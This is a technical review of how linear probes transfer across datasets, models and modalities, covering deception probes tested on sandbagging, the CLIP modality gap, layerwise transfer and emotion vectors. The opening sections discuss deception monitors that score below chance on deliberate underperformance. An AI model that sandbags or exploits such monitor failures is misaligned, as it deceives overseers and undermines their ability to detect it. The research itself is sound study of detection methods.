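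In text-only tests on five open language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, deception probes scored below chance. The probes learned to separate honest from deceptive responses in role-playing dialogues and were then tested on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. AUROC ranged from 0.157 to 0.273, with standard errors of at most 0.016, so sampling error cannot explain the result. With the sign reversed, the same probes would have scored between 0.727 and 0.843.

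Those figures are hard to interpret as evidence about deception. A larger model had written all the responses, and the five small models only processed the text. The role-playing examples were free dialogue and the sandbagging examples were multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have picked up a stylistic feature that correlated with deception in one set and with honesty in the other. The average score over all 30 transfers between the three datasets was 0.468, which looks like chance but includes these strongly reversed scores.

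*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal with a more obvious source. In one of its datasets, a model is asked to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, roughly as expected if it had partly learned ordinary truth with the labels swapped. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so there was a shared direction that the single-dataset probe had missed.

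Reversing the sign is an easy repair, but knowing whether to do it requires labelled examples from the new data. The right sign can also differ between models. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on answers that Gemma 3 models gave under instructions to be honest or to lie, and tested them on cases where a model's answer contradicted its estimated belief. AUROC was 0.217 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.215 for the 4-billion, 0.753 for the 12-billion and 0.147 for the 27-billion.

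### Alignment between contexts

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, prove a version of the cosine rule for any concept that occurs in two contexts. Their example is shape, in red objects and in blue ones. The probe's direction runs from the average red circle to the average red square, and α is the cosine between this direction and the corresponding one for blue objects. If the probe's scores on blue objects are roughly Gaussian, its error rate is approximately

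Φ(−α |u| / 2σ)

where u is the difference between the blue averages and σ is the standard deviation of the scores within each blue class. Setting |u|/σ to 3 and α to cos θ gives the error rates implied by the last column of the rotation table. An α of 0 gives 50% errors, and a negative α gives more than 50%.

The proposition assumes that the researcher has recentred the blue activations on the midpoint between the two blue averages. Recentring removes any offset, but finding the midpoint generally takes labelled examples. Raw activations still contain the offset, so a probe applied to them can do much worse than its alignment implies.

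Yang and colleagues also use a decomposition that accounts for offset and rotation together. Let y be +1 for a dog and −1 otherwise, and m be +1 for text and −1 for images. The four average activations can always be written as

μ(y, m) = a + y p + m q + y m r

for some vectors a, p, q and r. The displacement between the modalities is 2q. The dog direction is 2(p + r) in text and 2(p − r) in images, so r is the part of it that reverses between modalities. If r is zero, the directions match exactly. If r is at right angles to p, the result is a rotation, with

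cos θ = (|p|² − |r|²) / (|p|² + |r|²)

The probe falls to chance when r is as long as p, and below chance when r is longer. Compression is the case where r lies along p. If r = p/3, for example, the direction is the same in both modalities, but the image classes are half as far apart as the text classes.

The paper's theory predicts that nonlinear steps inside a network weaken alignment. To test this, Yang and colleagues removed the nonlinearity from the block just before the activations they measured in Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model. They used 18 concepts, such as English versus Spanish, each represented by 80 word pairs. Alignment rose for all 18, and probe transfer improved or held steady for 17. The average accuracy gain was only about one percentage point, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect more than its practical importance.

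### Probes moved from base to distilled models

Tsatsos compared the cosine rule with measurements across a change of model instead of modality. He trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to distilled versions that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning those models on reasoning text from its stronger R1 model. He also trained a new probe on each distilled model to serve as the native probe.

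| Base model | Base probe on base model, AUROC | Base probe on successor | Successor's own probe | Rotation | cos θ | Share of d' kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.86 | 0.95 |

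The rotations are substantial, yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.011 in either direction. This is partly because a native probe with an AUROC of 0.93 would still score 0.89 if it kept only 82% of the separation. The classes were also slightly easier to separate in the successors than in the base models, which offset some of the loss. The transferred probes scored 0.006 to 0.033 lower than the successors' own probes.

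The probes also kept more of the separation than the cosine rule predicts. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to w, where it does not affect a probe's output. For example, if w lies along the first of two coordinates and Δ changes from (3, 0) to (3, 2), the angle between w and Δ becomes 34°, but w·Δ is still 3. If the standard deviation is 1 along the first coordinate and 4 along the second, the best native probe reaches a d' of only 3.04, because the second coordinate is too noisy to help much. The old probe therefore keeps 99% of the available separation, though the cosine is 0.83.

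The evidence for this explanation is weak. The margins of error on the four shares range from ±0.11 to ±0.19, and instruction-tuned successors of the same base models showed no consistent excess over the cosine. There is stronger evidence that the angle was a poor predictor of the loss. Most of the 38 directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", also rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness.

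### Where the Gaussian picture breaks

The cosine rule holds only when activations vary equally in every direction, and real activations are far from that. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues estimate that the activations in their truthfulness data effectively occupy fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Weights on the remaining dimensions hardly affect the scores, but they count fully towards an ordinary cosine. For example, two probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine of −0.98, yet they give almost identical scores on data with a standard deviation of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second.

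Weighting the cosine by the covariance of the test data corrects this, giving +0.98 in this example. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte tested both measures in eight settings, covering truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. The weighted cosine between a transferred probe and a native one explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC in every setting, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. The weighted cosine requires labelled data from the new domain, which could be used to measure AUROC directly, so it is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

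If the two classes have different covariances, the AUROC formula still holds with Σ replaced by their average, but the midpoint may no longer be the best threshold, and the best boundary is usually curved. If the classes have the same mean and differ only in spread, every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. With standard deviations of 1 and 3 along a single coordinate, a classifier that uses only distance from the centre is right 74% of the time, and with many such coordinates it could be almost perfect.

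The scores may also not be Gaussian. In the example from *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, both classes have the same average score, so d' is 0, but AUROC is 0.67. Such large departures from a Gaussian seem uncommon in practice. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found that most of the score distributions they examined were close to normal. The heaviest tails were mainly in a dataset of sycophantic lies.

A concept may also occupy several dimensions, in which case a single angle describes it badly. Suppose that half the dog photographs differ from the non-dog photographs by 3 standard deviations along the direction the probe learned from text, and the other half differ only along a direction at right angles to it. The probe has an AUROC of 0.98 on the first half and performs at chance on the second, for an overall score of 0.74. A rotation of about 72° would give the same overall score, although here the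 probe fails on only half the dog photographs.

Kumar reports that deception is spread over several dimensions in Gemma 3. A probe restricted to the direction in which the activations varied most scored between 0.61 and 0.80, depending on the size of the model, and a probe using the top five such directions scored between 0.91 and 0.99. Kumar overstates this result in calling it a decisive rejection of the idea that a single direction encodes deception, because a linear probe on five directions still combines them into one weight vector, which is itself a single direction. The result does show that the direction separating the classes is not the direction of greatest variation. A comparison of text and images that used only the direction of greatest variation in each could therefore miss a concept that a linear probe could easily detect in both.

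## A constant offset between text and images in contrastive models

In CLIP's embedding space, a photograph usually lies closer to other photographs than to its own caption. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) put photographs and captions into one search index and used each item to search for its partner. With CLIP and SigLIP, a similar contrastive model, the searches mostly returned items of the same type as the query. They scored 0.0002 on NDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant items appear near the top of the first ten results. When each search could return only items of the other type, average recall was 0.85. The embeddings therefore match photographs with captions well, even though the two types lie in separate regions.

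Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, named this separation the modality gap and measured it as the difference between the two averages,

gap = (1/n) Σ xᵢ − (1/n) Σ yᵢ

where xᵢ is the embedding of the i-th photograph and yᵢ that of its caption. For 5,000 pairs from COCO, the gap in CLIP had a length of 0.82. Every embedding has length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart. They found similar gaps in contrastive models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

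### Where the gap comes from

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the state of the two encoders before training. A deep network tends to map all its inputs into a narrow cone. In a ResNet with random weights, the cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings averaged 0.99, and each new set of random weights produced a different cone. CLIP's image and text embeddings therefore start out in different cones, and training does not bring them together. When Liang and colleagues moved the two sets of embeddings towards each other, the training loss went up.

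Later experiments indicate that training alone can create a gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe, 2024) removed the proposed causes in a simulation and still found a gap at the end of training. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026), two encoders started with identical weights and received differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digits. Their embeddings overlapped at the start but separated almost immediately.

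This happened at a low temperature. The loss divides cosine similarities by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, and CLIP's temperature falls to 0.01 during training, which greatly magnifies small differences in similarity. Mager and colleagues argue that the loss pushes each embedding away only from non-matching embeddings produced by the other encoder, so moving the two sets of embeddings apart can reduce the loss. When they also used non-matching examples from the same encoder, the gap shrank. A gap can form even between two encoders that both take pictures of digits as input, so the gap in CLIP is not evidence that its text and image encoders represent concepts differently.

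### Measuring the gap between photographs and captions

Zhang and colleagues asked what the gap does to a classifier. They wanted to find the errors of image classifiers by testing them on sentences, so they mainly trained on images and tested on text. They say that a classifier h has cross-modal transferability if

E[ D(h(x), h(y)) ] ≈ 0

where x and y are the embeddings of a matching photograph and caption, and D measures the difference between the two predictions. For example, D can be 0 when the predictions agree and 1 when they differ.

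This definition requires only that a classifier's predictions agree across modalities, whether or not they are correct, so a classifier that answers "no dog" to everything satisfies it perfectly. On COCO, predictions from an image-trained linear classifier agreed across modalities 96.4% of the time, compared with 86.4% for a random linear classifier.

To explain the agreement, they measured the gap for each pair, g = x − y, and the gap for each class, which is the difference between the class's average image embedding and its average text embedding. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

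| Measurement in CLIP | COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gap, single pairs | 1.18 ± 0.03 | not measured |
| Length of the gap, classes | 0.88 ± 0.04 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| Cosine with the average gap, single pairs | 0.70 ± 0.06 | not measured |
| Cosine with the average gap, classes | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 0.83 ± 0.05 |
| Cosine between a centred image embedding and the average gap | 0.00 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.06 |

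Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gap is approximately a constant vector, particularly at the class level. The approximation is poor for single pairs, where a length of 1.18 and a cosine of 0.70 with the average gap imply a component of about 0.83 along the average gap and about 0.84 perpendicular to it. Averaging over a class reduces the perpendicular component to about 0.30 on COCO and 0.56 on ImageNet.

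The class-level figures matter more for a probe. If the gap between text and images is the same for photographs with and without dogs, the direction from no-dog to dog is identical in both. If the gap differs for the two classes, the directions differ too, and how much that matters depends on how far apart the classes are.

The last row of the table is meant to show that the gap is at right angles to the variation among images. The best evidence for this is the standard deviation of 0.06. A random direction in CLIP's 512 dimensions would give about 0.04, so images vary only slightly more along the gap than along a random direction. The average of 0.00 is much weaker evidence, because centred embeddings average to zero and their cosines with any fixed direction tend to cancel out.

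### Why a constant gap need not affect a classifier

The appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper proves that a linear classifier trained on images gives the same scores on text under three conditions:

1. Every matching pair differs by the same vector, x − y = g.
2. The gap is at right angles to the variation among images, so g·x is the same for every image.
3. After removal of the component along g, the image embeddings average to zero.

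The classifier has no constant term b. Instead, the proof subtracts the average label from every label, so the targets average to zero. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights.

For a single concept, let w be the weights and t the centred label. By the second condition, every image embedding has the form x = z + kg, where k is the same for all images and z is at right angles to g. The expected squared error is then

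E[(w·x − t)²] = E[(w·z − t)²] + k²(w·g)²

There is no cross term because z and t both average to zero. The component of w along g has no effect on w·z. It can only increase the last term and the penalty on the weights, so training sets it to zero. Then w·g = 0, and

w·x = w·(y + g) = w·y

The third condition is doubtful for real embeddings. Zhang and colleagues support it by reporting that on COCO, once the gap component is removed, the coordinates of the average image embedding have a mean of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.02. But a vector can be long even if its coordinates average to zero. With 512 coordinates and a standard deviation of 0.02, this vector has a length of about 0.45, nearly half the length of an embedding.

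If the average is not zero and the classifier has no b, training can use the component along the gap as a substitute constant. That constant takes a different value on text, which shifts every score. An ordinary probe avoids this because it has a b. As long as the penalty applies only to w, b can supply any constant that w could supply through the gap, without adding to the penalty, so training still removes the component of w along g. The third condition is then unnecessary, and the argument also covers logistic regression.

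For real classifiers, w·g is only approximately zero. Images hardly vary along g, so training on them constrains w only weakly in that direction. The gap in CLIP is more than ten times as long as the typical spread of images along it, so even a small weight in that direction can noticeably shift the scores when the classifier is applied to text.

### Transfer in both directions

Zhang and colleagues also ran the image-to-text test, and they repeated both tests after recentring, which means subtracting each modality's own average. The table gives the results for linear classifiers.

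| Trained on | Tested on | COCO, macro F1 | COCO, recentred | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, recentred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Images | 0.679 | 0.678 | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| Images | Text | 0.543 | 0.617 | 85.2% | 87.5% |
| Text | Text | 0.663 | 0.663 | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Text | Images | 0.483 | 0.477 | 49.5% | 50.5% |

On ImageNet, the image-trained classifier was more accurate on text than on photographs, because the stock phrases contain the category names. The gap between 85% and 50% therefore exaggerates the difference between the two directions of transfer. Compared with a classifier trained on the same type of data it was tested on, the image-trained classifier lost about 14 points on text, and the text-trained one lost about 21 on images.

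On COCO, whose captions are ordinary sentences, the image-trained classifier lost 0.12 in macro F1 on text, and the text-trained one lost 0.20 on images. The uniformity of the stock phrases, which Zhang and colleagues blame for the weaker text-to-image result, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Recentring helped image-trained classifiers more than text-trained ones. For classifiers trained on text and tested on images, like the dog probe, it recovered only one of the 21 points lost on ImageNet. The offset therefore caused little of that failure, as we would expect from the proof if the trained weights were already nearly at right angles to the gap.

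The COCO results for text-trained classifiers are less clear. Recentring reduced the average loss on photographs from 0.157 to 0.066, close to the native classifier's 0.050. Micro F1, which pools all the objects and so gives common ones more weight, rose from 0.532 to 0.578, but macro F1 fell slightly. Recentring evidently made the predicted probabilities much better without improving the yes-or-no decisions for rarer objects. A small neural network trained on the recentred captions reached a macro F1 of 0.617 on photographs, against 0.477 for the linear classifier, so a classifier could learn more about photographs from the captions than the linear one had. On ImageNet, however, the neural network did worse than the linear classifier.

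### Using text to find errors on images

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether sentences could predict where an image classifier would fail. One classifier learned to separate waterbirds from landbirds using training pictures in which 95% of the waterbirds appeared on water. Sentences describing waterbirds on land gave a predicted accuracy of 32.6% on pictures of them, and the actual accuracy was 32.3%. Further training on such sentences raised the classifier's accuracy on those pictures to 55.6%, without any new images.

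The predictions were much worse for pictures of coloured shapes. The classifier had been trained only on orange triangles and green squares. The text-based test correctly identified green triangles and orange squares as the worst cases, but it predicted 50.4% accuracy on pink triangles when the actual figure was 98.6%. Text-based tests can therefore rank failures usefully even when their accuracy estimates are far off.

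### What remains after recentring

Recentring makes the averages of the two modalities coincide, but the embeddings can still differ in other ways. In *The Geometry of Compromise*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the modality gap into a centroid gap, the distance between the two averages, and a distribution gap. To measure the distribution gap, they recentre both modalities, rescale every embedding to length 1, and take one minus the average cosine between matching pairs. In CLIP, recentring reduced the centroid gap from 0.686 to 0.020 but left a distribution gap of 0.685.

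The distribution gap is defined on recentred embeddings, so recentring them again could not have changed it. The lack of change is therefore not evidence that recentring leaves the structural mismatch intact, although Liu and colleagues present it that way. The value of the gap is more informative. A distribution gap of 0.685 means an average cosine of 0.315, so a photograph and its caption are still about 72° apart after recentring. Part of this angle must reflect content, since a photograph contains many details that its caption omits. A probe for dogs could still transfer if those details averaged out over many photographs.

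To test whether image embeddings could replace text embeddings, they also trained a small language model to turn CLIP's text embeddings back into captions, then gave it image embeddings instead. Recentring raised CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, only from 0.210 to 0.227. Fine-tuning CLIP to reduce both gaps raised it to 0.356 at the strongest setting, but accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs by the closest category name fell from 62.6% to 52.6%.

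Among the fine-tuned models, which used different settings of one method, the distribution gap predicted the caption score almost perfectly (R² = 0.986). AlignCLIP, a model by other researchers, had a smaller distribution gap than the original CLIP (0.550) but a CIDEr of only 0.112. Reducing the distribution gap therefore does not guarantee better transfer if the embeddings become less informative.

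### Different ways to remove the gap

Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) note in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* that earlier attempts to narrow the gap after training sometimes lowered performance. Sharma and Saxena found that the effect depends on the method and the task. In every combination of model and dataset they tested, a single direction accounted for at least 94.4% of the squared distance between the two averages. They compared four operations, three of which act only on that direction. The table gives the average change in each score.

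| Operation | Classification, accuracy in points | Retrieval across modalities, mean recall | Shared index, NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each modality's average position along the direction | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the coordinate along the direction | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete the coordinate and rescale to length 1 | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract each modality's full average and rescale to length 1 | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

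All four operations helped in the shared index, where the gap had kept photographs and captions apart, but they made ordinary retrieval worse. For classification, Sharma and Saxena compared each photograph with the text embeddings of the category names. Subtracting a fixed offset from the photograph changed 27% of the predictions, because the offset contributes a different amount to each category's score. Accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points, since 7.8% of photographs went from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right.

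Sharma and Saxena found that subtracting the full averages improved classification by about 2.5 points, averaged over several models and five datasets. Liu and colleagues found that recentring reduced ImageNet accuracy from 62.6% to 60.2%. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the first is an average, but they show that researchers can't assume recentring is harmless.

These tasks compare embeddings by cosine, without trained probes. For a frozen linear probe, subtracting one vector from every image has the same effect as changing b. Deleting a coordinate also removes any part of the concept that lies along it, and rescaling to length 1 multiplies each embedding by a different factor. A study that reports transfer "after removing the gap" therefore needs to specify the operation. Even after Sharma and Saxena subtracted the full averages, text and images remained distinguishable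 in 21 of the 23 combinations of model and dataset.

### Shared and modality-specific features

In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for the features responsible for this remaining difference. They trained sparse autoencoders on one million embeddings from each of six contrastive models, including CLIP. A sparse autoencoder approximates each embedding as a weighted sum of a few vectors, here about 20, chosen from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each dictionary vector stands for one recognisable feature. The researchers added a small penalty for representing a photograph and its caption with different features.

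Most of the resulting features were active for both text and images, and these accounted for nearly all the alignment between matching pairs. Others were active in only one modality. A few of these were very strong, behaved like constant offsets, and accounted for much of the gap. Other single-modality features responded to things such as poor cropping in photographs or patterns of names in text. Removing all the single-modality features made the text and image distributions nearly coincide, which shifting the averages had not done.

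The removal had little effect on retrieval in five of the six models, where the paper's measure of lost recall was at most 0.021. In the sixth, CLIP ViT-B/32, it was 0.125, so the claim that removal does not harm performance is too strong for that model.

Dhimoïla and colleagues also extend Zhang and colleagues' proposition to cases where the difference between modalities is not constant. If the modality-specific information is orthogonal to the shared information, removing it does not change the ranking of matches. A text probe that relied only on shared features should also transfer. A probe that used features found only in text would lose their contribution on photographs, and recentring could not restore it.

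The division into shared and single-modality features depends partly on how the autoencoder was trained. Without the added penalty, some single-modality features carried information about matching. On artificial data with no shared features, the penalty did not create any. The experiments use the autoencoder's reconstructions, which capture only about 75% to 88% of the variance in the original embeddings.

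### Transfer by layer in CLIP, DINO and MAE

Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, tested transfer inside image encoders, before the final embedding. An image encoder cannot take text tokens, so they used pictures of printed words. One input might be a photograph of a horse and the other the word "horse" in a particular font and size on a particular background. The same encoder processes both, so a probe trained on one kind of input can be tested on the other at any layer.

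Karki and colleagues compared three encoders, CLIP, DINO and MAE, each with about one billion parameters. DINO and MAE, unlike CLIP, had learned from images alone. DINO had learned to produce consistent features for different views of an image, and MAE to reconstruct hidden patches. At each layer, the researchers trained a logistic regression classifier on photographs from 143 categories and tested it on the printed category names, then did the reverse. They averaged the results from the two directions and also trained native classifiers for photographs and for printed words.

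In CLIP, native accuracy on photographs began to rise sharply about 40% of the way through the network, and native accuracy on words at about 60%. Transfer between photographs and words increased noticeably only in the last tenth of the network. A transferred probe would therefore have failed at most of CLIP's layers, including some where native classifiers already did well.

In DINO and MAE, transfer stayed near chance at every layer, although native decoding reached high accuracy on both photographs and words by 60% to 70% of the way through the network. The category was therefore linearly readable from either kind of input, but the two kinds did not share a code, so a classifier trained on one could not read it from the other. A test on ImageNet's 1,000 categories gave the same pattern.

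It is less clear that DINO and MAE represent the same concept in two ways. A classifier can recognise the printed word "horse" among 143 possible words from the shapes of its letters alone. Karki and colleagues found that classifiers for spelling and word length worked well in both models, while those for broad categories of meaning, such as animals or tools, performed close to chance. The models may therefore contain separate, unconnected representations of horses and of the letters h-o-r-s-e.

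CLIP's deepest layers connect words with what they refer to. Karki and colleagues compared each photograph with its correct name and with an unrelated word that differed by one letter, such as "house" for a photograph of a horse. In early and middle layers, both words were about equally similar to the photograph. The correct word became clearly more similar only in CLIP's deepest layers.

They report no transfer test with recentred activations, so part of the failure in DINO and MAE could come from an offset between photographs and pictures of words. Such an offset can push a 143-way classifier towards the same few wrong answers.

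Transfer can occur without training on captions. A DINO model with seven billion parameters, trained on eight billion images, showed clear transfer in its deep layers. Increasing DINO from 300 million to two billion parameters on a fixed set of two billion images had little effect, so the improvement may have required more data as well as a larger model. Selecting training images that contained more text improved transfer only modestly.

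## Different directions that still correspond: emotion concepts

Karki and colleagues' results for DINO and MAE left it unclear whether an offset caused part of the failure, and whether the models represented one concept in two forms or two unrelated concepts. Two studies of emotion bear on these questions, in models where text and images share a residual stream. Emotion is a useful test case because a story, a voice and a face can all express fear. The relations between emotions are also well studied, and psychologists often place emotions on two scales, valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how intense or calm it is).

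### Emotion probes across text, audio and images

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained linear emotion probes on one modality and applied them to another in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts text, audio and images. For each modality, they collected 25 examples each of anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness, 375 in all, and averaged the activations over each example's tokens. Chance for these five-way probes is 0.20.

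All six combinations of training and test modality beat chance. Probes transferred best to text, with an accuracy of 0.568 when trained on images and 0.558 when trained on audio. Accuracy from text to images must therefore be between chance (0.20) and 0.558. Each modality has only 125 examples, so a score near 0.56 has a margin of error of about 0.09, and the difference between training on images and training on audio is too small to interpret.

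Wang and colleagues take the asymmetry as a sign that text contains the most readable part of the shared information about emotion. But text may just be easier to classify, since a sentence can state a feeling that a photograph only suggests. Testing that explanation would require comparing each classifier with a native one, as Zhang and colleagues did in CLIP, where text-trained classifiers still lost more than image-trained ones.

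A probe can also lose accuracy between two text datasets, through ordinary domain shift. To estimate this loss, Wang and colleagues moved a probe between ISEAR and DailyDialog, and accuracy fell by 16.49 percentage points. The loss between text and images was 26.09 points larger, or about 42.6 points in total. This rules out ordinary domain shift, as they say, but only as the whole explanation. On these figures, it could still account for nearly two fifths of the loss. The subtraction also assumes that the text and image examples differ in subject and style about as much as ISEAR and DailyDialog do, and one pair of text datasets can't establish that.

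Valence transferred well, but it is doubtful that arousal did. The probes' accuracies were 0.853 for valence, 0.696 for arousal and 0.558 for the five categories, but these scores have different baselines. If the valence probe had to choose between pleasant (joy and calm) and unpleasant (anger, fear and sadness), always answering "unpleasant" would be right 60% of the time. A two-way arousal probe would have the same baseline, because anger, fear and joy are all high in arousal. On that assumption, the valence probe covered 63% of the distance from its baseline to a perfect score, the five-way probe 45% and the arousal probe only 24%.

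Wang and colleagues have better evidence that valence and arousal matter. When they removed those two directions, five-way transfer fell to 0.176, about chance. The part of the emotion code that text shares with the other modalities may therefore be mostly valence and arousal. If so, a transferred probe should often confuse anger with fear, because both are unpleasant and high in arousal.

### An offset left in the image activations

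When the text probe receives an image activation h, the procedure first subtracts the average text activation, μ_text, and then applies a whitening matrix W. Whitening rescales and decorrelates the activations until they vary equally in every direction. Wang and colleagues fit W to text as well. If we write h as the average image activation plus a deviation, h = μ_image + δ, the probe receives

W(h − μ_text) = W(μ_image − μ_text) + Wδ

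The first term is the offset, which adds a fixed amount to the score for each emotion. Any rotation or compression affects the second term. Transfer accuracy depends on both terms, so the 26.09 points attributed to modality could come from badly placed boundaries, wrong directions, or both.

Recentring the images on their own average would have removed the first term, and it would have been safe here because every emotion has the same number of examples in every modality. Not recentring is a more serious problem with whitening, because whitening stretches the directions in which text activations hardly vary and so enlarges any part of the offset between text and images that lies along them.

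The sample is also small for whitening. The activations have 3,584 dimensions, but 125 centred points span at most 124 of them, so the examples give no estimate of the variance in the other 3,460. Fully whitening so few points also puts every training example at the same distance from every other one. Wang and colleagues report that a classifier that picks the nearest class average was right 24% to 40% of the time before whitening and more than 90% afterwards. After full whitening, such a classifier would score 100% on its own training examples even if the labels were random, so the figure of more than 90% is informative only if it comes from held-out examples. Noise in the estimate of W could also cause some of the loss between modalities.

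The paper is mainly about steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In all three models tested, the best layer for steering was 7 to 10 layers away from the best layer for probing. In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding a joy vector at layer 18 changed the output about seven times as much as adding one at layer 27, where probes transferred best to text. The paper's headline figure is 26 times, but that compares steering four layers with steering one.

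### Text and image vectors for six emotions

In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) used vectors that contain no such offset. They studied Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3, three vision-language models with about eight billion parameters each. The first two are related because InternVL3.5 contains a language model from the Qwen3 family.

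The emotions were anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. For text, the researchers used three collections of stories written by different language models, with 1,200 stories per emotion. The stories seldom name the emotion. In the two collections the researchers generated themselves, the emotion word or a closely related word appeared in fewer than 1% of the stories they inspected. For images, they used two sets of real faces, AffectNet and RAF-DB, along with synthetic portraits and synthetic scenes. RAF-DB had between 281 and 500 images per class, and the other sets had 3,000 per class.

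For each model and collection, they averaged the activations of all examples of an emotion e at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, giving μ_e. They then subtracted the average over the six emotions:

d_e = μ_e − (1/6) Σ μ_e′

Next they removed the directions in which emotionally neutral examples varied most, enough to account for at least half the neutral variance, and rescaled the result to length 1. The subtraction cancels any offset that shifts all images equally, because that offset is part of every μ_e. Since the lengths are also fixed, the text and image vectors can differ only in direction.

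The image vectors distinguish emotions in images. In Qwen3-VL, the AffectNet vectors classified new AffectNet faces into six emotions with 51.4% accuracy, where chance is 16.7%. When asked directly about the same faces, the model was right 47.6% of the time.

The researchers compared every text collection with every image collection in each model, which makes 36 comparisons. The cosine between the text and image vectors for the same emotion, averaged over the six emotions, ranged from 0.15 to 0.31, or angles of roughly 72° to 81°. These similarities are small but well above the roughly 1/64 typical of random directions.

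Some of the angle between text and image vectors comes from the choice of material. Vectors from two story collections had cosines of 0.60 to 0.71, but vectors from two image collections had cosines of 0.30 to 0.68. In Ministral-3, the cosine between vectors from real faces and synthetic scenes was 0.30, about the same as the highest text-image cosine in the study (0.31). A researcher who compared stories with only one set of photographs could easily attribute to modality a difference that would also appear between two sets of photographs.

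### Leaving one emotion out

Vectors that point in different directions may still be arranged in the same way. If fear lies close to surprise and far from happiness in text, it may do so in images too. A rotation preserves all the angles within a set of vectors, so it can line up two sets only if their arrangements match. Xing and colleagues tested this by fitting a rotation to five emotions and checking whether it also worked for the sixth:

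1. Take the six text vectors and the six image vectors from one model, and set aside both vectors for one emotion, say sadness.
2. Centre the five remaining text vectors on their own average, and do the same for the five image vectors.
3. Find the orthogonal matrix R (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that brings the text vectors as close as possible to their image counterparts, by minimising Σ |v_e R − u_e|², where v_e is the text vector and u_e the image vector.
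4. Apply R to the text vector for sadness and compute its cosine with the image vector for sadness.
5. Repeat with each emotion set aside in turn, and average the six cosines.
6. Shuffle the emotion labels in one of the sets and run all the steps again, 500 times in total. The result is z, the number of standard deviations by which the real score exceeds the average shuffled score.

Testing the rotation on an emotion left out of the fit is essential because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions can line up almost any six pairs of vectors. When Xing and colleagues fitted the rotation to all six emotions and scored it on the same six, the cosines were between 0.89 and 0.98. When they replaced the image vectors with random directions, the cosine was still 0.86. Random directions scored zero when the emotion being scored was left out of the fit.

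For AffectNet and the two synthetic collections, the left-out cosine ranged from 0.29 to 0.53 and exceeded the original cosine in all 27 comparisons. The largest gain, from 0.27 to 0.53, was in Qwen3-VL, between one story collection and the synthetic portraits. The lowest z was 2.62, above the researchers' threshold of 2. The 27 comparisons reuse the same 18 sets of vectors, so they are much weaker evidence than 27 independent tests would be.

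The method's results can depend on more than the arrangement of the vectors. Five centred vectors span only four dimensions, so most of R is undetermined, and Xing and colleagues choose the version that changes everything else as little as possible. A left-out text vector that already resembles its image counterpart can therefore keep some of that resemblance after the rotation. Shuffling the labels destroys both this existing resemblance and the arrangement, so a high z does not distinguish between their effects.

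A comparison between models gives a cleaner result because emotion vectors from Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL had cosines of about zero, so there was no existing resemblance to preserve. When Xing and colleagues compared vectors the two models produced from the same collection, the left-out cosine was between 0.13 and 0.45, and all seven collections passed the threshold. The arrangement of the vectors alone can therefore predict a missing emotion, although this result compares text with text and images with images.

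The left-out emotion is also not fully independent of the other five. The vectors d_e sum to zero, so each is the negative of the sum of the other five. The later rescaling changes the proportions, but the left-out vector stays in the span of the others. This alone can't explain the high z scores, because the shuffled sets have the same property. The random directions don't have it, so comparing against their score of zero is a weaker test than it appears.

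### Why RAF-DB did worse

With RAF-DB as the image collection, the left-out cosine was only 0.08 to 0.21, and four of the nine comparisons passed the threshold. In eight of the nine, the fitted rotation left the vectors further apart than they were without it. A researcher who tested only these faces would have concluded that the arrangement of emotions hardly carries over from text to images.

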